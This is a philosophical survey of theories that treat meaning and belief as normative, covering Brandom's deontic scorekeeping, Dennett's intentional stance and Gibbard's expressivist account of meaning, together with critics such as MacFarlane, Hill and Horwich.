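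Norms have a different role in Williams's *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2021), which starts with physical facts and facts about the functions of perceptual and motor states. Williams then adds facts about which beliefs and actions are justified, and uses them to select the correct interpretation. The resulting attribution can still be a plain description of what Ruth believes or wants. But two interpreters who disagreed about whether she had any reason to stay dry could attribute opposite desires to her while agreeing about everything she would do. Her behaviour would not favour either attribution, so they would have to argue about reasons.

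## What does Brandom mean by treating belief as a commitment?

If saying what Ruth means by "plus" is partly saying how she ought to use it, a theory of meaning has to explain what makes that "ought" correct, and it can't do so by appealing to what people already mean. Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) explains it by how people treat one another when they talk. He reaches this answer by rejecting two simpler ones: that using a word correctly means following a stated rule, and that it means keeping to a regular pattern.

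### Neither rules nor regularities

A rule such as "Apply 'red' only to red things" is made of words, and Ruth can misapply it. If she could use words correctly only by following rules, she would need a second rule for the words in the first, a third for the words in the second, and so on forever. Brandom takes this argument from Wittgenstein, though *Brandom and the brutes* (Griffin, 2018) credits it to Lewis Carroll, as Brandom himself acknowledges. In Carroll's 1895 story, a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but won't draw the conclusion. Achilles adds another premise, that if the others are true then so is the conclusion. The tortoise accepts this too but still won't draw the conclusion, however many premises Achilles adds. At some point a reasoner has to move correctly from premises to conclusion without consulting another rule. Brandom infers that some norms must be implicit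 in what people do before anyone states them.

Brandom argues that the way people regularly use a word cannot settle how it should be used, because any finite stretch of conduct fits many regularities, just as Ruth's past sums fit both plus and quus. If she now calls a lime "red", she breaks the pattern of calling only red things "red" but keeps to the pattern of calling something "red" if it is red or is a lime she sees after today's breakfast. An observer who picks out one pattern as the one Ruth *ought* to keep to has assumed the norm that the regularity was supposed to explain. Brandom calls this problem gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to suit a party.

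Observing more people doesn't help, since everything a community has ever said is also finite. Defining an incorrect act as one of a type that people regularly punish doesn't help either, because the acts they have punished so far fall under many types, and people sometimes punish someone who did nothing wrong.

### The leaf and the hut

Brandom looks for norms in the way people treat one another's acts as correct or incorrect. He imagines a community without language whose members beat anyone who enters a certain hut without a leaf from a sacred tree. They treat the leaf as permission to enter, though they can't state the rule. An observer can describe the beating without using the word "ought". But if the penalty were losing the right to attend a festival, she would have to mention this second permission to describe how the community enforces the first. Brandom accepts that norms may always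 rest on further norms.

He calls commitments and entitlements deontic statuses, "deontic" meaning that they concern duties and permissions. Taking someone to have such a status is a deontic attitude. Brandom says that attitudes "institute" statuses, because nobody had any commitments until people began to treat one another as committed. *Pragmatism and Inferentialism* (MacFarlane 2009) explains that undertaking a commitment means doing something that entitles others to attribute it to you. One of Brandom's examples is the recruit who "took the queen's shilling". A man who accepted this coin from a recruiting officer had enlisted, even if he was drunk and didn't know what accepting it meant. Someone can have a commitment of this kind without knowing it, because it is a status and not a feeling or a resolution.

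### The parrot and the reporter

A parrot trained to squawk "That's red!" whenever it sees something red may be as reliable as Ruth. Reliability alone can't make the squawk a claim, because many simple things respond reliably to their surroundings. Iron rusts only in wet places, and a motion detector turns on the porch light only for large moving things. According to Brandom (2015), in *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice*, Ruth's remark differs from the squawk because it commits her to something. Unlike the squawk, it gives her and others a reason to make further claims, and they can ask her for reasons in return.

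Brandom identifies the content of a claim with this role in reasoning, its inferential role. He describes the role through three relations:

- **Preserving commitment:** anyone committed to one claim is also committed to another. Someone who says that boysenberries are red is committed to their being coloured.
- **Preserving entitlement:** being entitled to one claim gives a person some entitlement to another. A red sky at night entitles a sailor to expect fine weather, but a falling barometer can cancel this.
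- **Incompatibility:** commitment to one claim rules out entitlement to another. "I will work in my office all day tomorrow" and "I will drive you to the airport tomorrow afternoon" are incompatible.

These relations can depend on the meanings of words as well as on logic. Wu (2022), in *Robert Brandom on Semantics and the Objectivity of Conceptual Norms*, explains that the inference from "Jane is taller than Jones" to "Jones is shorter than Jane" is good because of what "taller" and "shorter" mean. People can make such inferences before they have any logical words. The word "if" then lets them state the inferences they have been making ("If it is red, it is coloured") and argue about whether they should make them. Brandom's title refers to this process of making inferences explicit.

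To use words like "red", Ruth must be able to respond to red things when she sees them and act on some of her commitments, as well as reason. Someone who treats her as a reliable reporter of colours will take her calling a thing red as a reason to call it red too, unless he knows, for instance, that the lighting is odd.

An assertion therefore gives Ruth both authority and responsibility. When she tells a colleague that the match is off, she licenses him to repeat it. If someone asks him how he knows, he can say that Ruth told him and leave her to defend it. If she can't defend it, she loses her entitlement to the claim and can't pass it on to him.

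### A scorecard for three people

Brandom compares conversation to a game in which every player keeps score on every other. The score records which claims each player is committed to and which of these she is entitled to. When Ruth asserts something, a scorekeeper updates the record in three steps:

1. Add to Ruth's commitments everything that, in the scorekeeper's view, the assertion commits her to.
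2. Add the entitlements that, in the scorekeeper's view, the assertion supports.
3. Remove her entitlement to any claim that is incompatible with something she is committed to.

Suppose Ruth tells Nora and Ivan that a yacht called the *John B.* is in the harbour. Nora believes that all the yachts in the harbour are sloops, which have one mast. Ivan has no opinion about this. Ruth then adds that the *John B.* has two masts. Nora objects that a two-masted yacht can't be in the harbour. Ruth answers that she saw it at the pier an hour ago, and Nora, who trusts Ruth's eyesight, gives up her belief that all the yachts there are sloops. The table shows the two records, leaving out obvious consequences.

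| Stage of the conversation | Nora's record of Ruth | Ivan's record of Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth says it is in the harbour | Committed and entitled to: in the harbour; a sloop | Committed and entitled to: in the harbour |
| Ruth says it has two masts | Committed to: in the harbour; a sloop; two masts. Entitled to none | Committed and entitled to: in the harbour; two masts |
| Nora gives up her belief about sloops | Committed and entitled to: in the harbour; two masts | As before |

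The first row follows an example of Brandom's, in which the scorekeeper's own belief about sloops adds a commitment that the speaker may not know about. After the second remark, Nora's record shows Ruth contradicting herself and Ivan's does not, though both heard the same words. Nora also removes Ruth's entitlement to the claim about the harbour, since on Brandom's account nobody is entitled to a claim without being entitled to what it commits her to. At the last stage, "a sloop" drops out of Nora's record because Nora has changed her mind, although Ruth has withdrawn nothing.

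For Brandom, the content of a sentence is roughly the change that asserting it would make to any given score. But Nora and Ivan make different changes in response to the same sentence, so they may seem to understand different things by it. Brandom accepts that the consequences of a claim depend on what else a person believes, but he denies that two people must have the same consequences in mind to communicate. They need to keep track of the differences, as Nora can when she works out why Ivan didn't object.

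Ordinary reports of belief help people to do this. "Ruth believes that" introduces a claim in terms that Ruth would accept, while "Ruth believes of" lets the speaker describe things in his own terms. If Ruth believes that her colleague wants his umbrella back, someone who knows that the colleague runs the chess club can say that she believes of the head of the chess club that he wants his umbrella back, even though she doesn't know that he runs it.

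### Beliefs, desires and contradictions

Whether Ruth believed at the start that the *John B.* was a sloop depends on what "belief" means. Nora's record lists the claim among Ruth's commitments, but Ruth would have denied it. Brandom thinks the word covers both the commitments a person acknowledges and those that follow from them, whether or not the person knows it. He therefore mostly uses what he calls doxastic commitment, the kind of commitment that an assertion expresses, where other philosophers use belief. An observer who wants to predict what Ruth will do needs to know which commitments she acknowledges, because she won't act on one she has never noticed.

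Brandom treats an intention as a practical commitment, which is a commitment to make something true. He treats a desire as a commitment to a pattern of reasoning. If Ruth wants to stay dry, she endorses inferences like "Only taking an umbrella will keep me dry, so I shall take an umbrella." She states that endorsement when she says "I want to stay dry." Brandom doesn't count her statement as a missing premise, since she could accept it as a premise and still do nothing, like Lewis Carroll's tortoise, who accepts premises but won't draw the conclusion. A duty works in much the same way but applies regardless of what people want. Anyone who accepts that civil servants must treat the public with respect will think that a civil servant should reason from "Doing this would be disrespectful" to "I shall not do it."

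Brandom claims that commitments explain contradictory beliefs better than causes do. He describes a microbiologist who concludes from a patient's symptoms that *E. coli* caused an infection. *E. coli* should not stain purple, but her sample is purple under the microscope. She now has incompatible commitments, much as someone can make two promises and be unable to keep both. She is entitled to neither commitment until she resolves the conflict, and the norms don't determine whether she should suspect the stain or the diagnosis. Brandom argues that if beliefs were states defined by the behaviour they cause, nobody could have two beliefs that cause incompatible behaviour.

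Functionalists can reply that a belief only *typically* has its effects. Brandom calls such adjustments ad hoc, which seems too harsh, because his own account doesn't let us predict what the microbiologist will do next. That prediction requires knowing how people usually respond when they notice a conflict.

### When everyone is wrong

Brandom wants to hold that attitudes institute statuses without implying that whatever a community treats as correct is correct. If everyone in a town treats the well water as safe although it contains lead, he wants to be able to say that they are all mistaken. On his account, no scorekeeper has to defer to the community. Each one records what other people are committed to and compares it with what she takes to be true, so she distinguishes between a claim that people accept and a claim that is correct. Scorekeepers differ over which claims are correct.

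For Brandom, "The water is safe" and "Everyone here takes the water to be safe" also differ in content, because they are incompatible with different claims. "The water contains dangerous lead that nobody has noticed" is incompatible with the first but not the second. So "safe" can't mean "what everyone takes to be safe", and a visitor can say that the whole town is wrong.

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas doubted that this secures objectivity, and Brandom calls the doubt understandable in *Facts, Norms, and Normative Facts*. Wu argues that it secures only a weak kind of objectivity, and that even this weak kind conflicts with the claim that attitudes institute statuses. The well example supports part of this criticism. It shows that scorekeepers *treat* truth as more than agreement, but it doesn't explain what makes one of them correct when they disagree, and Brandom allows no neutral scorekeeper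 who could settle the disagreement.

His account may also be circular. Commitments exist because people attribute them, but attributing a commitment seems to be just taking someone to have one. Brandom tries to break the circle by explaining the attitude through what a scorekeeper is willing to do, such as beating an intruder. MacFarlane works out what this would mean for assertions. Treating Ruth as committed to the claim that the boat is in the harbour would mean counting oneself entitled to sanction her, unless she is entitled to that commitment. The permission to sanction her is easy to understand, but the "unless" clause mentions entitlement to a commitment, which still needs explaining.

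MacFarlane calls this problem the crux, but doesn't claim that it is impossible to fix. If nobody can fix it, Brandom may still have described correctly how claims, reasons and sanctions depend on one another, but he would not have explained meaning in terms that people could understand without already understanding meaning. His starting point raises a similar worry, because *Making It Explicit* treats the concept of a social norm as basic. *Brandom on the sources of normativity* counts the book's first chapter among its least satisfactory parts.

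### Dennett's "stance stance"

Brandom and Dennett both explain having beliefs partly in terms of being treated by others as having them. Brandom calls Dennett's theory a "stance stance" because it explains believers by a stance others can take towards them. He objects that only a creature with beliefs can take the intentional stance, since taking it means attributing beliefs and making predictions from them. If Ruth's beliefs depend on an interpreter, the interpreter's beliefs need the same explanation, and so do those of whoever interprets the interpreter. Brandom ends this regress with a community whose members keep score on one another, and he holds that only such a community has original intentionality. On his view, a chess computer has only the content that its interpreters attribute to it.

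The objection is weaker than it looks, because Dennett requires only that the stance *would* succeed if someone took it. Ruth's beliefs therefore don't depend on another believer existing first. But his definition still refers to what an interpreter would predict, so it doesn't explain belief to someone who doesn't know what an interpreter is.

Dennett's essay "The Evolution of 'Why?'", which appeared in 2010 with a reply from Brandom, approaches the matter through natural selection. People who ask one another for reasons descended from animals that didn't, so the practice needs an explanation. Dennett holds that reasons existed in nature long before anyone could state them, and he calls these free-floating rationales. For example, a clam shuts its shell for a good reason, though neither the clam nor anyone else had to think of it. Griffin shares some of Dennett's concerns, and notes that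 Dennett also admires much of Brandom's work.

An evolutionary history of this kind can be correct without contradicting Brandom's account of scorekeeping. *Making It Explicit* describes what a group must do to count as making claims, however the group came to do it. Brandom holds that a community of extraterrestrials or digital computers would need the same structure as ours: the three relations between claims, plus perception, action and reliance on what others say.

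Brandom also uses this structure to fill what he sees as a gap in Davidson's theory. He agrees with Davidson that creatures are rational if we can interpret them, but thinks Davidson leaves open what their rationality consists in. Brandom proposes that we can interpret and talk to any group that has the full structure, and he calls this claim potentially falsifiable. An interpreter would have to keep score on the members as they do on one another, and could judge how well she was doing by how fluently she could converse with them.

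### The dog and the rabbit

A dog that chases a rabbit to its burrow and digs there seems to believe that the rabbit is inside. Brandom denies that the dog has beliefs in the full sense, since it can't give or ask for reasons. Its owner can usefully attribute beliefs to it, but the contents of these attributions come from the owner's language.

Griffin finds no good reason for this restriction. He accepts that giving and asking for reasons is enough to give states content, but thinks Brandom never shows it to be necessary. Brandom sometimes says he is offering only sufficient conditions, though Griffin thinks most of the book argues for necessary ones. Griffin also accuses him of treating what someone needs in order to attribute a belief as if it were what a creature needs in order to have one.

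Brandom can reply that a belief about a rabbit has to fit into a network of inferences, and that the dog lacks most of it. Griffin agrees that language makes far more inferences available, and that some beliefs about rabbits are therefore beyond a dog. But many people would struggle to reason from "if A then B" to "if not B then not A", and he doubts that a creature must be able to do this before it can believe anything about where a rabbit is.

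Some animals also appear to draw inferences. In 2004 Josep Call reported experiments in which great apes had to find food in one of two closed cups. When he shook only the empty cup, which made no noise, some apes chose the other. They may have inferred that the food was in the other cup because it wasn't in the silent one, or they may have learned a simpler rule about silent cups. Even if apes make such inferences, nobody has to hold them answerable for the conclusions, so Brandom could still say that they have no commitments. That reply convinces only someone who already accepts that content depends on being answerable to others.

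Griffin suggests that some animals may keep a kind of score without words. He describes a study by James Gould in which honeybees found food on a platform in the middle of a lake and danced in the hive to show where it was. Their nestmates didn't go, but many did when the researchers towed the platform to the far shore, as if the bees in the hive hadn't believed there was food on the water. Griffin doesn't rest his argument on this interpretation. The result is also doubtful, since Margaret Wray and colleagues reported in 2008 that honeybees did not reject dances for a feeder on a lake.

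### Is a commitment an "ought"?

Brandom presents commitment and entitlement as counterparts of obligation and permission. MacFarlane says he knows what it is to be obliged to pay his taxes but has no idea what it would be to be obliged "to the claim that frogs are amphibians". If commitment to a claim is an obligation, it should oblige a person to do something. It can't oblige her to assert all the consequences of the claim, because there are infinitely many. It might oblige her to show, when challenged, that she is entitled to her commitment, but this explanation is circular because it mentions the same commitment it is meant to explain.

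MacFarlane thinks a commitment is better understood as like a strike in baseball. A strike isn't an obligation, though a batter with three strikes has to leave the plate. MacFarlane imagines scorekeepers who never mention commitment or entitlement and just write sentences in a red column and a yellow column. They may punish a player who has a sentence in the red column that isn't in the yellow one. These scorekeepers are playing Brandom's game, but nobody would think "red" names a duty.

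In *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, Laurier (2009) also rejects the comparison with obligation and permission, and doubts that commitment is a normative notion. He proposes to describe inference as a relation between entitlements, which are normative, and *acknowledgements* of commitments, which are things a person actually does.

Brandom can drop the comparison and keep scorekeeping, since a strike in baseball matters only because of what the rules then require of the players. But commitments would then be normative only through their consequences. MacFarlane argues that Brandom's basic notions are in that respect no closer to practice than Davidson's notion of truth, which also gets its significance from its place in a larger theory of what people do. Truth is also arguably a standard for correct assertion. So anyone who wants to explain meaning through use can still choose truth conditions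 over inferential roles.

MacFarlane adds that the game has no role for the act of inferring one thing from another. Suppose a scorekeeper challenges Tom's claim that an apple is ripe, and he answers that it is a red Winesap. The scorekeeper can restore his entitlement because she herself thinks red Winesaps are ripe, even if Tom sees no connection. So entitlement is a poor guide to whether Tom has good reasons of his own. A scorekeeper could fix this by also recording what Tom bases his claims on, but she would then need to know something about how he thinks as well as what he has said.

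Gibbard, who published a commentary on *Making It Explicit* in 1996, criticizes the idea that norms are facts of a special kind. His own theory explains a claim about what someone ought to do by the state of mind the claim expresses. Someone applying this theory to the scorecard would start with Nora's state of mind when she calls Ruth committed, and would not need to find a status that Ruth has acquired.

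## What does Gibbard mean by saying that the concept of meaning is normative?

Suppose a friend tells Ruth that she ought to take an umbrella. They already agree that it is raining and that she hates getting wet. Gibbard thinks the friend need not be pointing out any further fact. The friend has worked out what to do in Ruth's position, and "ought" expresses the result, much as "Let's go" expresses a decision. Philosophers first developed this kind of view, called expressivism, for ethics, and Gibbard extended it to claims about what words mean.

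### From norms to plans

Expressing a state of mind is different from reporting it. "I disapprove of lying" reports an attitude, so it is false if the speaker doesn't disapprove of lying. For an expressivist, "Lying is wrong" expresses disapproval without describing the speaker. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Gibbard held that a normative judgement expresses acceptance of a system of norms. In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), he described the state of mind expressed as more like a plan.

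These plans cover beliefs as well as actions. Gibbard (2009), in *Concepts of Concepts as Normative*, gives the example of natural selection. We ought to believe in it, but David Hume, with eighteenth-century evidence, had no good reason to. Someone with this view plans to believe in natural selection if she has our evidence, but not if she has Hume's. She can also plan for being someone else. Hill (2013), in a review of *Meaning and Normativity*, uses the example of Julius Caesar, who started a civil war by crossing the river Rubicon. To think that Caesar ought to have turned back is to plan to turn back if one is ever in his position.

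Gibbard adapts an argument from G. E. Moore against defining "ought" in other terms. Someone can admit that tormenting a chicken would gratify him most, yet deny that he ought to do it, without contradicting himself. He would be contradicting himself if "ought" just meant "would be most gratifying", as a hedonist might claim. Gibbard thinks there is no contradiction because asking what one ought to do is asking what to do, and a fact about gratification doesn't settle what to do until someone makes a plan.

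### "Means" implies "ought"

Kripke claims that if Ruth means plus, she *should* answer 125 to 68 + 57. Gibbard takes this as a claim about the concept of meaning. His book *Meaning and Normativity* (2012) defends two versions of it. According to the weak thesis, claims about meaning imply claims about what someone ought to accept, without any other normative assumption. For example, if Ruth's sentences "Snow is white" and "Nothing is white" mean what they mean in English, she ought not to accept both. According to the strong thesis, "ought" and the terms we use to describe nature are enough to define meaning completely.

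This "ought" concerns reasons for belief, not the benefits of believing. If a demon were going to destroy humanity unless Ruth believed both that snow is white and that nothing is white, she would have an excellent reason to try, but Gibbard holds that in one sense she still ought not to believe it. What she ought to accept also depends on her evidence. Even if she means weasel by "weasel", she need not accept "That is a weasel" every time she looks at one, because in thick fog she couldn't tell it from a related animal, the fisher.

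Gibbard says that the concept of meaning is normative but the property it picks out is natural, so what makes Ruth's word mean what it does may be an ordinary fact about her dispositions. An "ought" can rest on ordinary facts like this. For example, Ruth ought to take an umbrella because it is raining and she would be wet and miserable without one. But people can agree on the facts and still disagree about what she ought to do.

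Gibbard describes two theorists, Jerry and Tyler, who disagree about what a speaker means. Toppinen (2014), in *Review of Allan Gibbard's Meaning and Normativity*, presents their dispute using a learner who adds small numbers correctly but answers at random when the numbers are over 50. Everyone around her uses "+" for a version of quus, so they answer 5 when the numbers are large. Jerry goes by the learner's own dispositions and by what is simplest, and concludes that she means plus. Tyler goes by her community and concludes that she means quus. They agree about what everyone would say, but on Gibbard's account they disagree about whether she *ought* to answer "125" or "5" when asked for 57 + 68. Either way, some of her random answers will be mistakes, so the account also leaves room for error.

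### Understanding "phlogiston" without believing in it

Whether Ruth ought to accept "Dogs bark" depends on both her evidence about dogs and what "dog" means. Gibbard has to separate the two, which Quine doubted anyone could do. Gibbard takes his method from Paul Horwich, who explains meaning by how people actually use words. The method goes back to Ramsey and Carnap.

Chemists in the eighteenth century thought that burning and rusting released a substance called phlogiston. A simplified version of their theory is "Phlogiston is a substance that escapes when things burn or rust." If *T*(*x*) means that *x* is such a substance, the theory is *T*(phlogiston). Three other sentences are useful here:

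- **The Ramsey sentence:** there is a substance that escapes when things burn or rust. In symbols, ∃*x* *T*(*x*).
- **The Carnap sentence:** if there is such a substance, phlogiston is one. In symbols, ∃*x* *T*(*x*) → *T*(phlogiston).
- **Its companion:** if there is no such substance, nothing is phlogiston. In symbols, ¬∃*x* *T*(*x*) → ¬∃*y* (*y* = phlogiston).

The Ramsey sentence states the chemical claim without using the word "phlogiston". Adding the Carnap sentence restores the whole theory, so the Carnap sentence contributes only the meaning of the word. A modern chemist can understand the word without believing in the substance, because she rejects the Ramsey sentence but can accept the Carnap sentence and its companion, which together make up a "Carnap pair".

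Horwich thinks, roughly, that someone means phlogiston by a word because she implicitly accepts this pair. Gibbard thinks that she *ought* to accept it, whatever her evidence and whatever she supposes, as long as the supposition respects the meanings of the other words in the theory. The requirement has to cover suppositions as well as evidence because two theories might fit all possible evidence equally well and still make different claims about the world.

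"Substance" and "burn" need meanings too, so Gibbard arranges words in a sequence, with each Carnap pair using only earlier words. The sequence starts with logical words and words for what people observe. For example, if a word means "if", a speaker ought not to accept "If it rains, the match is off" and "It is raining" while rejecting "The match is off". If a word means "dog", a speaker who seems to see a dog in plain view ought to accept "That's a dog", unless she has reason to suspect it is a disguised sheep. Two words have the same meaning when their sequences of "oughts" match. A sentence is analytic, or true by meaning, when one ought to accept it on every supposition that respects the meanings of the words.

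Gibbard admits that he has only a sketch of how the sequence begins. Hill has a further worry about the later words, because psychologists find that people often apply a word by comparing things with remembered examples, or with a typical case they couldn't put into sentences. If these comparisons help to fix meaning, Carnap pairs leave out part of the meaning.

### Ruth, Pierre and "chien"

Gibbard then has to say what plan someone makes when she judges what a foreign word means. Suppose Ruth speaks only English, Pierre speaks only French, and Ruth judges that his word "chien" means DOG. (Gibbard uses capitals to name the meaning of an English word.) Pierre is looking at a dog, and Ruth thinks he ought to believe it is one. Her plan for the case of being Pierre can't be to accept the English sentence "That's a dog", since Pierre doesn't know English. She also can't just plan to believe the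 thought THAT'S A DOG, because Gibbard explains believing a thought as accepting a sentence that means it, and Ruth would already have to know which French sentence does.

His solution, which he takes from the philosopher R. M. Hare, is for Ruth to imagine that she is about to become Pierre:

1. Still thinking in English, she supposes that in a moment she will be Pierre, with all his characteristics. She plans what to believe about the situation she will be in, and settles on "That's a dog."
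2. She plans which sentence to accept once she *is* Pierre and has only his French. Going by his dispositions to accept and reject French sentences, she settles on "Voici un chien."
3. She makes similar pairs of plans for other situations, such as hearing a bark or seeing a sheep.
4. She checks whether her plans match, with "chien" in the French sentences wherever "dog" is in the English ones.

Gibbard holds that having plans that match in this way is part of judging that "chien" means DOG. Ruth relies on much the same evidence as Quine's linguist. But that evidence doesn't determine her plan, and someone else could know everything she knows about Pierre and plan differently.

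"Plan" has an unusual sense here, since Ruth will never be Pierre and people can't usually decide what to believe. Toppinen reports that Gibbard treats these plans as preferences about hypothetical cases, and says that planning to believe something relates to believing it as ordinary planning relates to willing an act. Toppinen doubts this comparison because a plan to believe something doesn't lead to the belief in the way that someone's plan to set off at noon may lead her to choose a particular bus that she believes will get her there. If "planning to believe" only means judging what one ought to believe, it can't explain that judgement.

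Morton (2014), in *Skookumchuck, Kiidk'yaas, Gibbard*, argues that nobody could make such a plan for Caesar, because nobody could take in everything he knew and cared about. A modern reader who says that Caesar ought to have turned back may be announcing an incomplete plan, which could be wrong by Caesar's own standards. Or she may be saying what a perfect planner would do in his place, but then she is stating a true or false opinion rather than expressing a plan of her own. Morton proposes that the speaker both expresses approval of an idealised point of view and gives her opinion of what someone with that point of view would recommend. This better explains how people revise such judgements when they learn more facts, but it is no longer a purely expressivist account.

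### What did Newton mean by "mass"?

Ruth is unlikely to disagree with Pierre's other interpreters about "chien". Gibbard's main example of a real disagreement comes from physics, and he takes it from the philosopher Hartry Field. In Newton's theory, a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and its mass stays the same however fast it moves. Its momentum therefore changes at a rate equal to its mass times its acceleration, so it made no difference whether Newtonians said that force equals mass times acceleration or that force equals the rate of change of momentum.

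In Einstein's special theory of relativity, these two formulas are no longer equivalent, and no single quantity has all the properties that Newton attributed to mass. Rest mass stays constant, while relativistic mass increases with speed. For example, a body with a rest mass of 1 kg has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kg at three-fifths of the speed of light.

| Newtonian claim | If "mass" means rest mass | If "mass" means relativistic mass |
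|---|---|---|
| Mass does not change with velocity | True | False |
| Momentum equals mass times velocity | False | True |

Now suppose Pierre is a physicist in 1880 who uses the word "masse". Some people say he means relativistic mass, and others say rest mass. Thomas Kuhn thought that Newtonians meant something that had no equivalent in Einstein's terms. Quine thought there was no fact about which quantity they meant, and Field thought their word referred ambiguously to both. More facts about Pierre may not settle the question. If someone had shown him the evidence for relativity, he might have been confused about what to say.

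Gibbard doesn't claim to know the answer, but on his account these people disagree about which French sentences Pierre ought to accept, given Einstein's evidence. If Pierre means relativistic mass, he ought to accept the French for "Momentum equals mass times velocity". If he means rest mass, he ought to reject that sentence and accept the French for "Mass is constant when velocity changes".

Hill objects that people who agree on all the facts could disagree for a simpler reason, which is that our everyday concept of reference may be purely factual but too vague to settle what a seventeenth-century word refers to in a twentieth-century theory. Evers, in another review of *Meaning and Normativity*, presents Gibbard with a dilemma. If some natural property makes it true that Pierre means rest mass, the facts do settle what he means, so the example gives no reason to call meaning normative.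 If no natural property does, Gibbard can't say that meaning something is a natural property.

Gibbard can answer Evers that one side points to a natural property of Pierre's usage and says it makes him mean rest mass, while the other points to a different one and says it makes him mean relativistic mass. Both sides agree that he has both properties but disagree about which one matters. In *Reply to Commentators*, Gibbard (2022) also says he never meant to claim that treating meaning as normative removes indeterminacy. On his view, saying that the meaning of "masse" is indeterminate amounts to advising people not to settle which of these sentences to accept if they are Pierre. This doesn't answer Hill, because vagueness would also explain why people who know all the facts still disagree.

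### Does the "ought" come from meaning or from belief?

The main argument for the weak thesis is that an "ought" seems to follow automatically from a claim about meaning. Hill suggests that it follows only with the help of assumptions that people leave unstated. From the premise that "La neige est blanche" means that snow is white, Gibbard infers that Pierre ought to accept this sentence if he has undefeated evidence that snow is white. Hill writes out the argument in full:

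1. In French, "La neige est blanche" means that snow is white.
2. Anyone who has undefeated evidence for something ought to believe it.
3. If a sentence in someone's language means something that he ought to believe, he ought to accept the sentence.
4. So if Pierre speaks French and has undefeated evidence that snow is white, he ought to accept "La neige est blanche."

On this reading, the "ought" in the conclusion comes from the second and third premises, and the first can be purely factual. The third premise mentions meaning, but Hill thinks it is only a requirement that people keep the sentences they accept in line with what they think.

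Gibbard's demon doesn't refute this, because it shows that the "ought" isn't about the practical benefits of belief, whereas Hill's second premise is about evidence. Hill also describes cases where the inference seems weaker. Suppose a father has evidence that his beloved daughter committed a serious crime, and believing it would devastate him. Hill thinks we hesitate to say that he ought to accept the sentence, because we are relying on a rule about evidence that has exceptions. Gibbard could reply that we hesitate because we are thinking of the father's welfare, which Gibbard's "ought" leaves out.

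Boghossian (2022), in *The Normativity of Meaning Revisited*, makes a similar objection. His early argument derived an "ought" from correct use, but he now agrees with its critics that this doesn't follow, since a speaker may want to mislead people. Gibbard avoids this point by talking about what speakers ought to accept rather than what they ought to say. Boghossian replies that this "ought" comes from the nature of belief. Ruth can hope that snow is white as well as believe it, and different norms apply to hoping, so it seems more natural to trace each norm to the attitude than to the content that the two attitudes share.

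He adds that believing something doesn't always involve accepting a sentence. Infants and animals have beliefs, and an adult looking around a room forms many beliefs without putting them into words. Gibbard agrees, and proposes that beliefs without words get their content in the same way, from what someone who has them ought to infer and from their links with experience. He admits that this requires a way to identify a belief before saying what follows from it, and that he doesn't have one.

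Gibbard has a better answer to the point about hoping. He uses an "ought" to explain why "Snow is white" implies "Something is white". On his account, if someone ought to believe that snow is white, she ought to believe that something is white if the question comes up. The implication then carries over to other attitudes. If Ruth intends to dance, for instance, she intends to do something. Boghossian takes it as given that snow can't be white if nothing is, so he needs a separate explanation of why one content implies another. This is an advantage for Gibbard, but it doesn't show that his "ought" follows from meaning alone.

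### Sentences one ought to accept come what may

If Carnap pairs give words their meanings, there must be sentences that a speaker ought to accept whatever happens. Hill points out that followers of Quine deny this, because they think the right evidence could require us to give up any sentence, even a law of logic. If they are right, the obligations in Gibbard's theory don't exist, and the theory implies that most words have no meaning. Gibbard could say that the obligations hold only for some evidence and suppositions, but he would then have to explain which, and Hill sees no easy way to do that.

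Carnap pairs are less exposed to this doubt than ordinary scientific claims. Chemists gave up phlogiston without giving up the pair, because the companion sentence specifies what to conclude if the theory is false. But scientists don't always treat a word this way. People once used "atom" for the smallest, indivisible pieces of matter. When physicists split what chemists had been calling atoms, they could have announced that atoms didn't exist, but they kept the word. Gibbard can say that "atom" had changed its meaning, and he would say something similar about a Newtonian who learned about relativity and began to distinguish rest mass from relativistic mass. A follower of Quine will ask what makes this a change of meaning rather than a change of mind. Gibbard answers that it depends on what people ought to have accepted with the old word, which appeals again to the obligations that Quine's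 followers deny.

### The cannibal's theory of "green"

Baker, in *Intuitions about Disagreement Do Not Support the Normativity of Meaning*, criticises the argument that appeals to people like Jerry and Tyler, who agree on all the facts and still disagree about meaning. People disagree in the same way about words that nobody thinks are normative. They can know everything about a human being's development and disagree about when that person began to exist, or they can disagree about whether the Pope is a bachelor.

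Baker then uses an example of Hare's to identify a feature that "good" has and these other words lack. A missionary meets cannibals who use a word that sounds like "good" to recommend and reward things, but they apply it to collecting skulls and enslaving rivals. We naturally take them to mean GOOD and to disagree with the missionary about what is good. But if they called everything green "red" and everything red "green", we would think their colour words had different meanings from ours.

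To test whether "means" behaves like "good", Baker imagines Jerry and Tyler visiting an island of cannibals who study meaning. They discuss Jenny, who applies "green" to green things. People in her community are disposed to apply it to green things before a certain date and to blue things after it, so they are following the property philosophers call "grue". Jerry says Jenny means GREEN, and Tyler says she means GRUE. A cannibal who accepts all the same facts says she means RED. Jerry and Tyler seem to really disagree, but the cannibal seems to be using "means" for something else. Baker concludes that "means" doesn't behave like "good".

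One might defend the cannibal by adding that he makes different plans from Jerry and Tyler. Baker replies that the cannibal knows how Jenny responds to words, so if he wants her to understand him, he will talk to her as they would. This reply doesn't quite address Gibbard's theory, which is about what to accept if one *is* Jenny, not how to talk to her. But the rest of the example counts against the argument from disagreement. A cannibal who planned, as Jenny, to accept "That's green" when looking at something red would not obviously be giving a theory of what she means.

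Baker thinks the cannibal example fails because a theory of meaning has to explain much of what people actually say, whereas a theory of goodness doesn't have to explain what they do. He accepts that meaning could both be normative and explain speech, but thinks this is hard to combine with expressivism, because it is unclear how a plan about what Jenny ought to accept could explain why she says "green".

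Gibbard says the greatest blunder he knows of in his book is its failure to address how meaning can explain what people say if the concept of meaning is normative. He now answers by analogy with the claim that a revolution broke out because the regime was bad. This can mean that some feature of the regime, such as its brutality, both made it bad and caused the revolution. Similarly, Jenny's meaning GREEN can explain what she says because it consists in some natural property of how she uses the word, and that property causes her to say what she does.

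In *Obligations of Meaning*, Horwich (2022) objects that facts about use may explain both what Jenny ought to accept and what she goes on to say, without the "ought" explaining anything. Gibbard can avoid this objection only if the facts about use *constitute* what she ought to accept, as molecular motion constitutes the temperature of a gas. Horwich finds that implausible, because physicists identified temperature with molecular motion on the grounds that the motion explained the effects of temperature, and nobody argues this way for claims about what people ought to do. In his reply, Gibbard grants that there may be two coherent ways to understand the concept of meaning, his own and Horwich's purely naturalistic one. He also grants that the advantages favour Horwich's more than he used to think.

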